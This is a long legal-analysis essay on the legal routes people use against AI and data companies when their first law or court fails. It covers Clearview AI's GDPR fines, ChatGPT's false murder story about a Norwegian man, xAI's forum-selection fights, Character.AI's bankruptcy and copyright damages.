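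These regulators did not have to stretch the law, because Clearview had no consent, was using face measurements to identify people, and had told nobody. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it, so the regulators avoided the problem that stopped Vermont. They then had to enforce their decisions against a company in New York. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) describes how Greece sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where nobody from Clearview came to receive it. No treaty requires American courts to enforce such fines, and courts do not generally collect another country's public penalties. A Greek official told the reporters that the authority had imposed the maximum to "name and shame" and did not expect payment.

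Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said that it could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell a person's nationality from a photograph. That is true, but the company told an American court in 2020 that it had blocked searches of pictures whose location data placed them in Illinois. It could presumably do something similar for France, though it would miss many pictures.

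Regulators have had more success against organisations in their own countries than against Clearview itself. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they risk heavy penalties if they use it. The Dutch authority is also investigating whether it can fine Clearview's directors. According to PPC Land, directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the power to stop it, and knowingly let it continue.

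On 28 October 2025, noyb went further and filed a criminal complaint in Austria. The GDPR lets member states create criminal offences for data protection breaches, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. According to noyb, Clearview's managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. But prosecutors would have to prove that the managers intended to profit unlawfully or to harm the people concerned, which a regulator does not have to prove to impose a fine. A complaint is only a request that prosecutors act. As far as is publicly known, no authority has yet penalised or charged any Clearview manager.

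### The UK case

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine in court. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, overturned both the fine and the order. The judges accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, but decided that data protection law did not cover it because by then the company served only foreign police and security agencies and their contractors.

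The American litigation may have unintentionally helped Clearview in Britain. The ACLU settlement, signed a week before the ICO issued its notices, made Clearview's withdrawal from most private business permanent, and that withdrawal gave the company its best defence against the ICO.

The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal restored its jurisdiction, finding for it on three of its four grounds (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Upper Tribunal found that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, and that the law would apply anyway because Clearview's database is so closely connected with its customers' monitoring. Faegre Drinker (2025) pointed out that the second finding extends the law to service providers that make their clients' monitoring possible. The tribunal also held that a private company does not escape data protection law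 by selling to foreign governments. It sent the case back to a new First-tier Tribunal panel to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine was justified.

That panel has to wait, because Clearview obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and has not yet given judgment. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, set out the three questions before it:

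- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK
- if not, whether its work "relates to" monitoring by its customers
- if so, whether that work is exempt because the customers are foreign states

Privacy International, which has joined the case on the ICO's side, argues that Clearview loses outright if the answer to the first question is yes, since the company does not claim a state's exemption for its own activities. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. That may be right if the company really cannot tell British faces from others, but the threat to its business also reflects how many people it included in its database without asking.

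Even if the ICO won completely, it would still have to collect the fine from a company in New York. It would be better placed than the Greek authority in one respect, because Clearview has taken part in the British proceedings and so could not claim that it never received the papers.

### What Clearview paid and what it changed

| Proceeding | Result so far | Payment | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
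| ACLU suit, Illinois biometric law | Settled, May 2022 | No damages | Most private customers lost access; Illinois residents can opt out |
| US class action, several state laws | Settlement approved March 2025, overturned July 2026 | None | None required |
| Vermont, consumer law | Dismissed, December 2025 | None | None |
| California, privacy and consumer law | Trial due March 2027 | None | None yet |
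| France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands, GDPR | Penalties of €95.7 million; orders to stop and delete | None | No sign of deletion |
| Austria, GDPR | Order to erase one person's data | No fine imposed | No general change |
| UK, data protection law | £7.5 million fine; jurisdiction under appeal | None | None yet |

The bans did little to slow Clearview, judging by its own figures. Privacy International described a database of more than 10 billion faces when it explained its complaints. The figure was over 30 billion in the Austrian decision of 2023 and, according to Fortune (2024), more than 50 billion on Clearview's website by September 2024. By October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb.

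The narrow Illinois statute changed Clearview's business more than the much broader GDPR did, mainly because the company was within an American court's reach and faced statutory damages that could have bankrupted it. As the Seventh Circuit noted, Clearview has also extended its opt-out to other states with new privacy laws, including California and Virginia. It did so without a ruling against it there. But an opt-out helps only people who know about the company, and none of these proceedings has stopped it from collecting photographs for police use.

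### A false murder story and the duty of accuracy

OpenAI has an office in Dublin and many European customers, so European regulators can collect fines from it. The legal difficulty with chatbots is instead deciding what accuracy means for a system that generates plausible text.

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had breached its duty to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the false output and adjust the model.

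Mark Walters, the American radio host, sued for defamation. In May 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. The journalist found out within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial, for three independent reasons:

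- a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors and said it could not open the document
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, which he had to prove as a public figure
- he admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he had never asked for a correction

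Holmen would have had an even weaker defamation claim, because he typed the question himself and could not show that anyone else had seen the answer. Under data protection law he does not need to show that. He also does not need to prove carelessness or loss, at least to obtain an order. Noyb argues that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. But noyb specialises in data protection and would have used that law anyway, so the complaint is not evidence that Holmen moved from one law to another.

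OpenAI has two serious answers. The first is that the GDPR requires only "every reasonable step" to correct inaccurate data, judged by the purpose for which the company uses them. The ICO suggested in a 2024 consultation that a chatbot for writing stories need not be as accurate as one that people use for information. This defence is weak for a product that millions use to look things up, but it might excuse an occasional error that the company had tried hard to prevent.

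The second answer concerns correction. A developer can block certain answers about Holmen, but it cannot find the false sentence in the model's weights and edit it, because the model composed the sentence when Holmen asked. Regulators disagree about whether the weights contain personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in December 2024 that it depends on the model. If the weights contain no personal data, Holmen could object to the output but might have no right to have the model changed.

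By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but he has obtained nothing more so far. The Norwegian authority had announced no decision by the end of 2025, and noyb's earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth had gone from Austria to the Irish authority, which supervises OpenAI's European business. Holmen's claim looks stronger than that of Walters, who lost in court within two years, but the regulator may take years to consider it.

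If Holmen wanted money, he would have to go to court and prove some harm. The Court of Justice decided in 2023 that the harm need not be serious. The UK Supreme Court may decide otherwise in *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), a case about police officers whose pension statements went to old addresses. In October the court was still considering whether such claims must pass a threshold of seriousness. A high threshold would hurt people with claims like Holmen's, who may have suffered little beyond distress.

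### Is data protection becoming a law of everything?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2018 article, *The Law of Everything*. As sensors and data analysis spread, she argued, almost any information will relate to an identifiable person. Her example was a street in Eindhoven where researchers used data, including weather data, to study and influence how visitors behaved. On a wide reading of the law, even the rainfall there could be personal data. She feared that demanding duties applied to everything would become impossible to obey or enforce, and that people would stop taking them seriously, though she did not object to protecting people from such projects. Michal Bobek, then an advocate general at the Court of Justice, gave a similar warning in 2021.

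Defenders of the law reply that legislators made it broad on purpose. The Court of Justice said so in the 2017 exam case, pointing to the words "any information". Breadth is also useful in practice, because each photograph that Clearview copied was public and usually harmless, and the danger came from combining them. A law that covered only information already known to be sensitive would have allowed the collection and then applied too late. The law's breadth also doesn't make it strict, since a company with a sensible purpose and modest risks can usually continue using personal data, and there are exemptions for household use and, in varying forms, for journalism.

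The Clearview and Holmen cases do not settle this argument. Face measurements and a murder accusation against a named man would be personal data under any definition, so a narrower definition would not have helped either company or made the Clearview fines easier to collect. Purtova's warning about unenforceable law looks right in Clearview's case, but because of where the company is located, not how much the law covers.

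The critics have a stronger point about data protection claims that get round limits in other laws. In 2023 the *Daily Mail* printed a photograph of Dale Vince, a green energy businessman and Labour donor, beside a headline about a different donor, described as a "sex pest". Vince lost a libel claim because English libel law assumes that people read the whole article, and the text made clear who the donor was. In July 2026 he won damages under data protection law in the Court of Appeal (Tobitt, 2026, *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition*). Many people read only the headline, so the result seems fair to Vince. But judges developed the libel rule to protect publishers from claims based on a partial reading, and data protection law's duty of fairness now gives claimants a way past it. An AI company in Britain that relies on a warning at the bottom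 of the screen, as OpenAI did in Georgia, should not assume that the warning would be enough to defeat a data protection claim.

The European Commission has accepted part of the criticism. In November 2025 it proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, and that developers should be able to rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. The first change would not help Clearview, whose business is identifying people. The second would help developers like OpenAI defend their training, but would leave the duty of accuracy in place.

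## How do companies respond when claims move to another law or court?

A company facing claims under several laws can defend each one on its merits, but it often has cheaper options. It can challenge a new statute before anyone enforces it, as xAI has done without success so far in Minnesota, or ignore a foreign penalty, as Clearview has. AI companies have also chosen which court hears a case, trained their models in another country, blamed a user, changed the product, settled and filed for bankruptcy. Some of these steps make harm less likely, while others only reduce what the company can expect to lose in court, without changing the product.

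### xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair

On 15 January 2026, St. Clair sued xAI in New York over Grok's sexualised pictures of her. The same day, xAI moved her case from state to federal court and sued her in Texas. The company said she had broken her user agreement, which required her to sue in Texas, and asked for an unspecified sum, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. St. Clair's lawyer said she had never seen a defendant do this.

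xAI relied on a forum clause, a term that names the courts where the parties must bring any dispute. Its 2025 terms named the courts in Tarrant County, Texas. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that a version in force since April 2026 names the federal court for the Northern District of Texas and the state courts in two counties. X has had a similar clause since November 2024, although its headquarters are outside that district. The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that X was "doing a form of judge shopping". Judge Reed O'Connor, one of the few federal judges in Fort Worth, is hearing xAI's suit against St. Clair. His 2023 financial disclosure listed shares in Tesla, another of Musk's companies.

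The law professor John Coyle argued in Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* that a court should refuse to enforce the clause if X admitted choosing judges likely to favour it, because that would undermine public faith in impartial courts. But he thought X would never admit this and would instead cite a reason such as the convenience of its Texas lawyers. A judge would then have to decide whether to believe that reason, so the argument is hard to win.

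St. Clair told Fortune that the terms did not apply because she was suing over images other people had made of her, not over her own use of the platform. The New York court still enforced the clause on 23 June, so her case could not stay there. PPC Land reports that she had conceded seeing the terms. In Texas, she asked O'Connor to throw out xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported that xAI was still asking the court in August to let the suit continue.

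The transfer could also affect which law applies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that when a judge moves a case under a valid forum clause, the new court uses its own state's rules for choosing the governing law. New York law may still apply under those rules, since St. Clair lives in New York. But her claim under New York's statute on sexually explicit fakes now depends on how a Texas court reads Texas's rules.

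So far xAI has obtained a court it prefers and several months of delay, and St. Clair has had to defend a second lawsuit. None of this changed what Grok can do. The second lawsuit may also discourage other victims, who could reasonably fear that suing in their home state will bring a damages claim against them.

### When do online terms bind a user?

A federal judge usually starts from the Supreme Court's 2013 rule that forum clauses "should control except in unusual cases", which the order in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2025) quotes before sending an earlier suit against X to Texas. But the rule assumes that a valid contract exists. A claimant can avoid the clause in three ways:

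- by showing that no contract was formed, because the user never agreed to the terms
- by showing that the clause does not cover this kind of dispute
- by showing that enforcing it would defeat an important public policy

Most of the recent fights over Grok have been about whether a contract was formed.

| Claimant and complaint | What xAI wanted | Evidence of agreement to the terms | Result in 2026 |
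|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, altered images | Move to Texas | She conceded seeing the terms | Moved, June |
| Austin Skaggs, disclosure of Grok chats | Move to Texas | Notices at the foot of the sign-up and chat screens | Stays in California, 13 August |
| Four people, altered images | Move to Texas and pause the case | Three clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms; nobody alleges that the fourth used X | Stays in California, 28 September |
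| Devin Rose, automatic renewal of a subscription | Private arbitration | A notice on the sign-up page | Stays in court, 22 October |

Courts routinely enforce online terms that a user accepts by ticking a box, but seldom enforce terms that are only linked on the site. Grok used a method between the two, a line of text saying that anyone who continued was agreeing to the terms. In California, such a notice binds a user who did not read it only if it was reasonably conspicuous and the user then took an action that clearly showed agreement.

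In Skaggs's case, Judge Beth Labson Freeman examined the sign-up screen, which had a black background and four buttons for signing up by X, email, Apple or Google. Below the buttons came the words "Already have an account? Sign in", then empty space, then the notice in small grey type with white links. She reasoned that a new user who reached the line about existing accounts would assume nothing below it mattered. On the chat screen, the box for typing questions was in the top third and the notice was at the very bottom, with links that were not underlined.

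Freeman agreed with xAI that Skaggs should have expected some terms, because he had opened an account when he did not need one and had used Grok repeatedly to discuss his health and finances. But that did not mean he had notice of them. She also distinguished earlier rulings in favor of Musk's companies, including one in which the links were blue and sat between the buttons, and another in which X had shown a banner for a month.

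Goldman thought in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the problems would be very easy to fix, for instance by putting the notice above the buttons or requiring a separate click. The ruling therefore mainly protects people who signed up on the old screens. If xAI adds a tick box, its next users will probably be bound by the terms.

When four people sued over altered images, xAI argued that the three who used X had agreed to changes in the platform's terms by clicking "Got it" twice each and by keeping their accounts. Their lawyers answered that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. One of the three had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions. The court refused to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

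Arbitration can matter even more than the choice of court. Rose says that a one-month SuperGrok subscription renewed without his agreement and cost him $30 a month for three more months. Few people would bring an individual case over $90, and arbitration clauses usually rule out class actions. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise kept the case in court because the notice on Grok's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. She did not rule on whether the renewals were lawful.

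Public policy helps some claimants even when they agreed to sue elsewhere. In April 2025 a federal judge in California refused to send Californian users of OnlyFans, a subscription site, to the English courts. The forum clause covered their claims, but the judge refused to enforce it because they would have lost much of their right to bring class actions. Claimants from outside California did not get the same protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025).

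### People who never signed up

A contract normally binds only the people who made it. Exceptions include people who were meant to benefit from the contract or who rely on it in their own lawsuit. A woman whose neighbour uploads her photograph to Grok fits neither exception. She has no account, and her claim would be the same if xAI had no terms at all. Among the four claimants, the closest example is South Carolina Roe, who alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

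The law is less settled for a victim who has an account. St. Clair's argument seems right in principle, since her injury did not depend on her ever having used Grok. A Canadian court accepted a similar argument in March 2025, ruling that X's clause did not cover harm caused by other people reading defamatory posts about the claimant (Singh, 2025, *B.C. Court of Appeal rules forum selection clause doesn't apply*). That ruling does not bind American courts, and the outcome depends largely on how broadly a company words its clause. A person whose picture strangers have altered may therefore have to sue in Texas because she once signed up for the service, while a victim without an account can sue at home.

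### Training abroad and selling at home

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by choosing where to train a model. In the Getty appeal, which the Court of Appeal has yet to decide, the music industry argues that the High Court's ruling lets companies train abroad and sell at home.

Suppose a developer copies British songs in a country that allows it and trains a model on them. British copyright law does not apply to the copying because it happened outside Britain. The developer then offers the model to British customers. On the High Court's reading, the rule against importing infringing copies does not apply either, because the model's weights contain no songs. A songwriter has no British claim until the model produces something too close to one of her songs. A rival that trained in Britain could need licences for the same music, so the ruling also gives developers a reason to train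 elsewhere.

Stability argues that the weights are not a copy of anything, and the High Court accepted that reading. On that view, where the model was trained makes no difference to the import, and an owner who objects to the copying can sue where it happened.

The music industry has the better argument about consequences, because the right to sue abroad is worth little if foreign law permits the copying. But Stability has the better reading of the statute, since a court that called every imported model an infringing copy would have to explain where the copy is. Parliament can amend the Act that the High Court was interpreting. Songwriters may also be able to avoid the problem by persuading a British court that a model contains their lyrics, as GEMA persuaded the court in Munich.

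The European Union has tried to remove the advantage of training AI models elsewhere. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright owners' opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. However, a preamble is not binding by itself, and the European Commission, not copyright owners, enforces the duty.

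The Getty case is not evidence that Stability trained abroad to escape British law, since developers have ordinary reasons to train in the United States, which has more of the computers they need. But whatever its motive, Stability never had to defend its training in a British court, and rights holders were no better off.

### Suing the user

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users in Texas. It accused the man, who was already facing criminal charges in South Carolina, of getting round Grok's safeguards to make child sexual abuse material. xAI's terms include an indemnity, which is a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that xAI wants him to pay if any of his alleged victims sue the company, and describes the case as probably the first by an AI lab against a user over how he used its product. Microsoft sued a group in 2024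 over harmful pictures made with an image generator, but it accused them of stealing access keys and hacking the service, whereas there is no evidence that the man xAI sued hacked Grok.

xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The phrase matters because judges have used similar words about Section 230. In the Roommates.com case, the Ninth Circuit said that a site does not help to create unlawful content merely by giving users neutral tools. If a court accepted the description, xAI could argue that its users supplied the images and that it is immune from the victims' claims.

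A design defect claim depends instead on whether the company should have made foreseeable misuse harder. Here xAI's own rules may count against it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons", which suggests the company knew people would try. Techdirt's Mike Masnick also objected that xAI was suing someone for using the tool in a way the company had made possible.

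The indemnity itself is unlikely to save xAI much money. One person cannot cover the kind of losses that led SpaceX to set aside more than half a billion dollars. Texas courts also do not normally make someone pay for another party's own negligence unless the contract expressly says so, and the victims' claims include negligence. xAI must also show that the user agreed to the terms, and two California judges have since found that it could not show this for other users. The indemnity does not bind the victims, so they can still sue xAI, which would then have to recover the money from the user.

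Suspending and reporting abusive users is more useful to victims than suing them for money. xAI says that its reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2026 have led to at least 244 arrests. But a victims' lawsuit described by Techdirt alleges that in one case xAI sent the clearing house only the original photograph, then did not respond when police asked for the images Grok had made and for internet address information that would have helped identify the man responsible. If these allegations are true, xAI could do more for victims by answering such requests than by winning its own suit.

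### Changing the product or settling

When a company changes its product after a complaint, a court may have little left to order. Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples, and Getty then dropped its claim over the model's outputs. The block stopped Stability's own service from producing more such pictures, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it without the block.

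How much a change helps depends on whom it covers. In January, X promised that Grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothing, but only in places where that is illegal, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. A woman's protection could therefore depend on where the person altering her photograph was. X also limited image creation to paying accounts, saying this would improve accountability. Paying users are easier to trace, but the limit did not stop abusers who were willing to pay. The changes did not satisfy the Amsterdam District Court, which imposed daily fines over Grok's image generation on 26 March, according to PPC Land.

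In American courts, a company usually cannot end a request for a court order just by stopping the conduct after it is sued. It must show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. A claim for damages over past harm continues either way. Character Technologies had already stopped open-ended chats for American under-18s when Kentucky sued it, and the state still sought penalties. For children, though, that change probably mattered more than any fine, because it took effect without a trial.

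A settlement pays the claimant sooner and spares both sides the risk of losing, but it also keeps a court from deciding the legal question. Megan Garcia's settlement left open whether Section 230 protects a chatbot, and Anthropic's settlement with authors ended the case before an appeals court could rule on fair use. The next claimant has to argue these points from the beginning, which suits a company that fears a bad precedent more than the cost of one settlement.

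Whether a settlement reduces harm depends on its terms. Clearview changed its business under its settlement with the ACLU but paid no damages. Anthropic paid authors under its settlement, and its models stayed in use.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening offer of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits were one cause among several, so the filing is weak evidence that the company planned to escape them.

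The company used Chapter 11, which lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells its assets. As in Lovo's Chapter 7 case, the filing automatically stops private lawsuits against the company over earlier conduct. A family with a pending injury suit must file a claim in the bankruptcy, although a federal trial court still decides how much an injury or death claim is worth if the parties cannot agree. Families are normally paid after lenders with security over the company's assets, and a buyer can often take those assets free of old claims. Some families may recover more from insurance or from other defendants, such as Google, which the filing does not normally protect.

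Public enforcers are in a stronger position. Bankruptcy law lets a state continue a suit to enforce its consumer or safety laws, so Kentucky can still seek an order against the company and ask a court to set penalties. To collect any penalties, though, it has to claim alongside other creditors.

The states also used the bankruptcy to protect users. Their October request to the court was a notice that reserved their right to object to a sale and covered privacy, child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). They did not need to prove that the chatbot had injured anyone, because a bankruptcy court has to approve the sale.

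Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, said in early December that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. That price alone would not cover the company's stated debts, even before any injury award. The service will keep running and users' data will go to the buyer, but the company says the accounts and data of under-18s will not be transferred.

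That exclusion is a gain for children, and it came less than two months after the bankruptcy filing. But it can only protect users the company knows are under eighteen, and both Garcia and Kentucky complained that the company's age checks were weak. A thirteen-year-old who gave a false date of birth may be recorded as an adult, and the buyer would then get that child's chats along with the adults'.

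## What is gained and lost when a claim moves to a second-best law?

A person who cannot use the best law against an AI company may still win under another. The sum available under the second law and the conditions for getting it are usually different, and sometimes the money goes to the state instead of the person harmed. How much a claimant loses by switching depends on these differences and on how many other people can bring the same claim.

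### What each law pays, and who receives it

On paper, copyright is the most generous of these laws for an individual. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), an owner can choose between two kinds of award at any time before final judgment. The first is the owner's actual loss plus any further profit the infringer made from the infringement. To prove that profit, the owner only has to show the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the money came from something other than the copied work. The second is statutory damages, the fixed sums per work that put Anthropic at such risk. The owner gets one such award per work, however many copies the company made. A court can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

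New York's two consumer statutes allow much smaller awards. Someone injured by a deceptive practice can recover their loss or $50, whichever is greater, according to the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025). If the company broke the law knowingly, a court can raise the award to three times the loss, up to $1,000. For false advertising, the $50 figure rises to $500 and the $1,000 limit to $10,000, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-E* (2014).

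Under New York's publicity statute, a claimant can get a court order to stop the conduct and damages for the injury, and a jury can add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, if the company knowingly broke the law (New York State Senate, *Action for injunction and for damages*, 2024). The statute sets no fixed sum for damages and does not provide for legal fees.

Illinois residents are better off under the state's biometric law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Right of action* allows a person the fixed sums that Clearview's accusers relied on, or their actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees.

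| Law | Sum without proof of loss | If the company knew | Legal fees | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | $750 to $30,000 per work, if registered in time | Up to $150,000 per work | Possible, if registered in time | Copyright owner |
| New York deceptive practices law | $50 | Three times the loss, up to $1,000 | Possible | Injured person |
| New York false advertising law | $500 | Three times the loss, up to $10,000 | Possible | Injured person |
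| New York publicity statute | None | Exemplary damages set by a jury | No provision | Person whose identity the company used |
| Illinois biometric law | $1,000 | $5,000 | Possible | Person whose data the company took |
| New York civil penalty for false advertising | Up to $5,000 per violation | No separate figure | Not applicable | The state |
| GDPR fine | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Intent can raise the fine | Not applicable | Public funds |

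The last two rows have the largest potential totals, but the victim receives none of the money. The New York penalty "shall accrue to the state", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-D*. GDPR fines also go to public funds, so the people in Clearview's database would have received nothing from the European fines even if the company had paid them all. Victims who want compensation have to sue separately.

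New York widened its deceptive practices law on 17 February 2026, but mainly for the attorney general, who can now also act against unfair and abusive practices, whether or not they were aimed at consumers. Harm to people who are not consumers now counts. Private claimants can still sue under the law only over deception. A woman whose photograph a stranger altered with an AI tool could ask the attorney general to act under the new wording. The state could get an order to stop the practice and make the company behind the tool hand back money it had obtained unlawfully, but she might get nothing because she never paid the company.

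### What late registration would have cost Lehrman and Sage

Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, a court cannot award statutory damages or legal fees for an infringement that began before the owner registered the work. The owner of a published work can keep both remedies by registering within three months of publication. According to the House of Representatives report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, Congress wanted to encourage registration and considered these remedies "extraordinary". An owner who registers late can still recover actual damages and the infringer's profits, and get an order to stop the infringement.

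Linnea Sage made her recording in 2019, and Lovo played part of it to investors in 2020. The Copyright Office had registered her work and Paul Lehrman's by the end of August 2024, more than three months after they sued. Oetken did not have to consider section 412 when he let Sage's claim continue, but given those dates, it would almost certainly have ruled out statutory damages. Instead of asking for up to $150,000, she would have had to prove what she lost when Lovo used, without the right licence, a short clip from a recording it had paid her $400 for.

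The actors also alleged that the clip was still on Lovo's website in September 2024, after registration. That probably would not have entitled them to statutory damages. In *Southern Credentialing Support Services, LLC v. Hammond Surgical Hospital, LLC* (2020), the Fifth Circuit cited an earlier ruling that an infringer who copied a map before registration does not owe statutory damages for copying it again afterwards. It extended the rule to an infringer who violates one of the owner's rights before registration and a different one afterwards. The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but in 2007 the Second Circuit, which Oetken has to follow, took a similar view of a continuing series of infringements. The training claim would have faced the same limit, because Lovo had made the clones long before 2024.

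The publicity claim was therefore probably worth more to both actors than the copyright claims, even though copyright has the larger figures in the table. Under the publicity claim, they could seek lost income and exemplary damages. Voice-over projects pay from hundreds to thousands of dollars each, and the actors alleged that customers might have used Lehrman's clone in hundreds of thousands of projects. Lovo said sales were negligible. A jury would have had to decide how many of those customers would otherwise have hired an actor. The number might have been small, since people came to Lovo to avoid paying actors.

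A famous singer can prove a larger loss. When Tom Waits sued over an imitation of his voice, the jury awarded him $375,000 for his loss, of which $100,000 was the market value of his services and most of the rest was for injured feelings. It also awarded him $2 million in punitive damages.

### A worked example

The value of a legal route to a claimant is the chance of winning multiplied by the award, minus the cost of bringing the claim. Suppose a claimant can choose between Route A, a strong law with a large award but doubtful prospects, and Route B, a weaker law that is easier to win under.

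| | Route A | Route B alone | Route B with 100 claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Award per person | $150,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per person | $30,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Value to each claimant | $30,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Company's expected payout per claimant | $60,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |

Route A is worth $30,000 (0.4 × $150,000, less a $30,000 cost), and Route B is worth $4,000 (0.7 × $20,000, less a $10,000 cost). If a court closes Route A, the claimant can still use Route B, so the loss is $26,000 rather than the full $30,000.

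The company gains more than the claimant loses. Its expected payout falls from $60,000 to $14,000, a saving of $46,000. The claimant loses $26,000 overall, because they also spend $20,000 less on legal costs. The lower payout can also reduce the company's incentive to prevent injuries. If prevention would cost $30,000, it costs less than the expected payout while Route A is open, but more once Route A closes.

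Pooling claims recovers part of the loss. If 100 people share a $200,000 lawsuit under Route B, each pays $2,000 and the claim is worth $12,000 to each after costs. Pooling can also make the weaker law more expensive for the company. If only ten of the 100 could afford to sue under Route A, the company would expect to pay $600,000 in total, compared with $1.4 million if all 100 joined a case under Route B.

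Pooling claims matters most when the fixed sum is small. New York's minimum for false advertising is $500, so with the same 70% chance of winning, each claim is worth $350 before costs, and a case that costs $200,000 needs at least 572 people to break even. A federal class action can bring that many people together. A New York rule bars class actions for a statutory minimum sum unless the statute allows them, but the Supreme Court held in 2010 that the rule does not apply in federal court.

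The example leaves out that an American claimant would normally plead both laws in one lawsuit. If the joint case cost $35,000, the two outcomes were independent, and the claimant could collect only the larger award, the case would be worth $33,400. Closing Route A would then cost the claimant $29,400. In practice, the outcomes are often linked, because both may depend on the same disputed fact.

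The example also assumes that the company can pay. Lovo listed assets of about $245,000 when it went bankrupt. That would be about $2,450 for each of the 100 claimants, and a 70% chance of $2,450 is worth less than the $2,000 each had spent.

The formula leaves out some of what claimants want, such as an order to stop, an admission, or a precedent for the next person. It also leaves out delay, a claimant's fear of losing, and the possibility that the loser pays both sides' lawyers. Settlements can differ from the formula's result too, because a company may pay to avoid a small chance of a ruinous judgment, as Anthropic probably did.

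### Verdicts that do not name the wrong

In 1931 federal prosecutors charged the gangster Al Capone with failing to pay income tax, because they could not easily prove his worse crimes. Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, argue that such prosecutions harm the public even when they are fair to the defendant. Voters who see a murderer convicted of murder learn that the killing happened and that the police solved it. They learn much less from a conviction for tax evasion, and other gangsters learn mainly to avoid publicity and appear to pay their taxes. Richman and Stuntz thought the Justice Department had a similar problem after charging terrorism suspects with immigration offences, because it could not easily show the public that it had caught terrorists.

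Their argument was about criminal charges, so it applies here only by analogy, but some AI cases fit it well. The FCC fined Steve Kramer for displaying a false phone number, so the fine did not establish that cloning a president's voice to mislead voters was wrong. Developers could learn from Anthropic's settlement that they should buy the books they train on, which is not what most authors were asking for.

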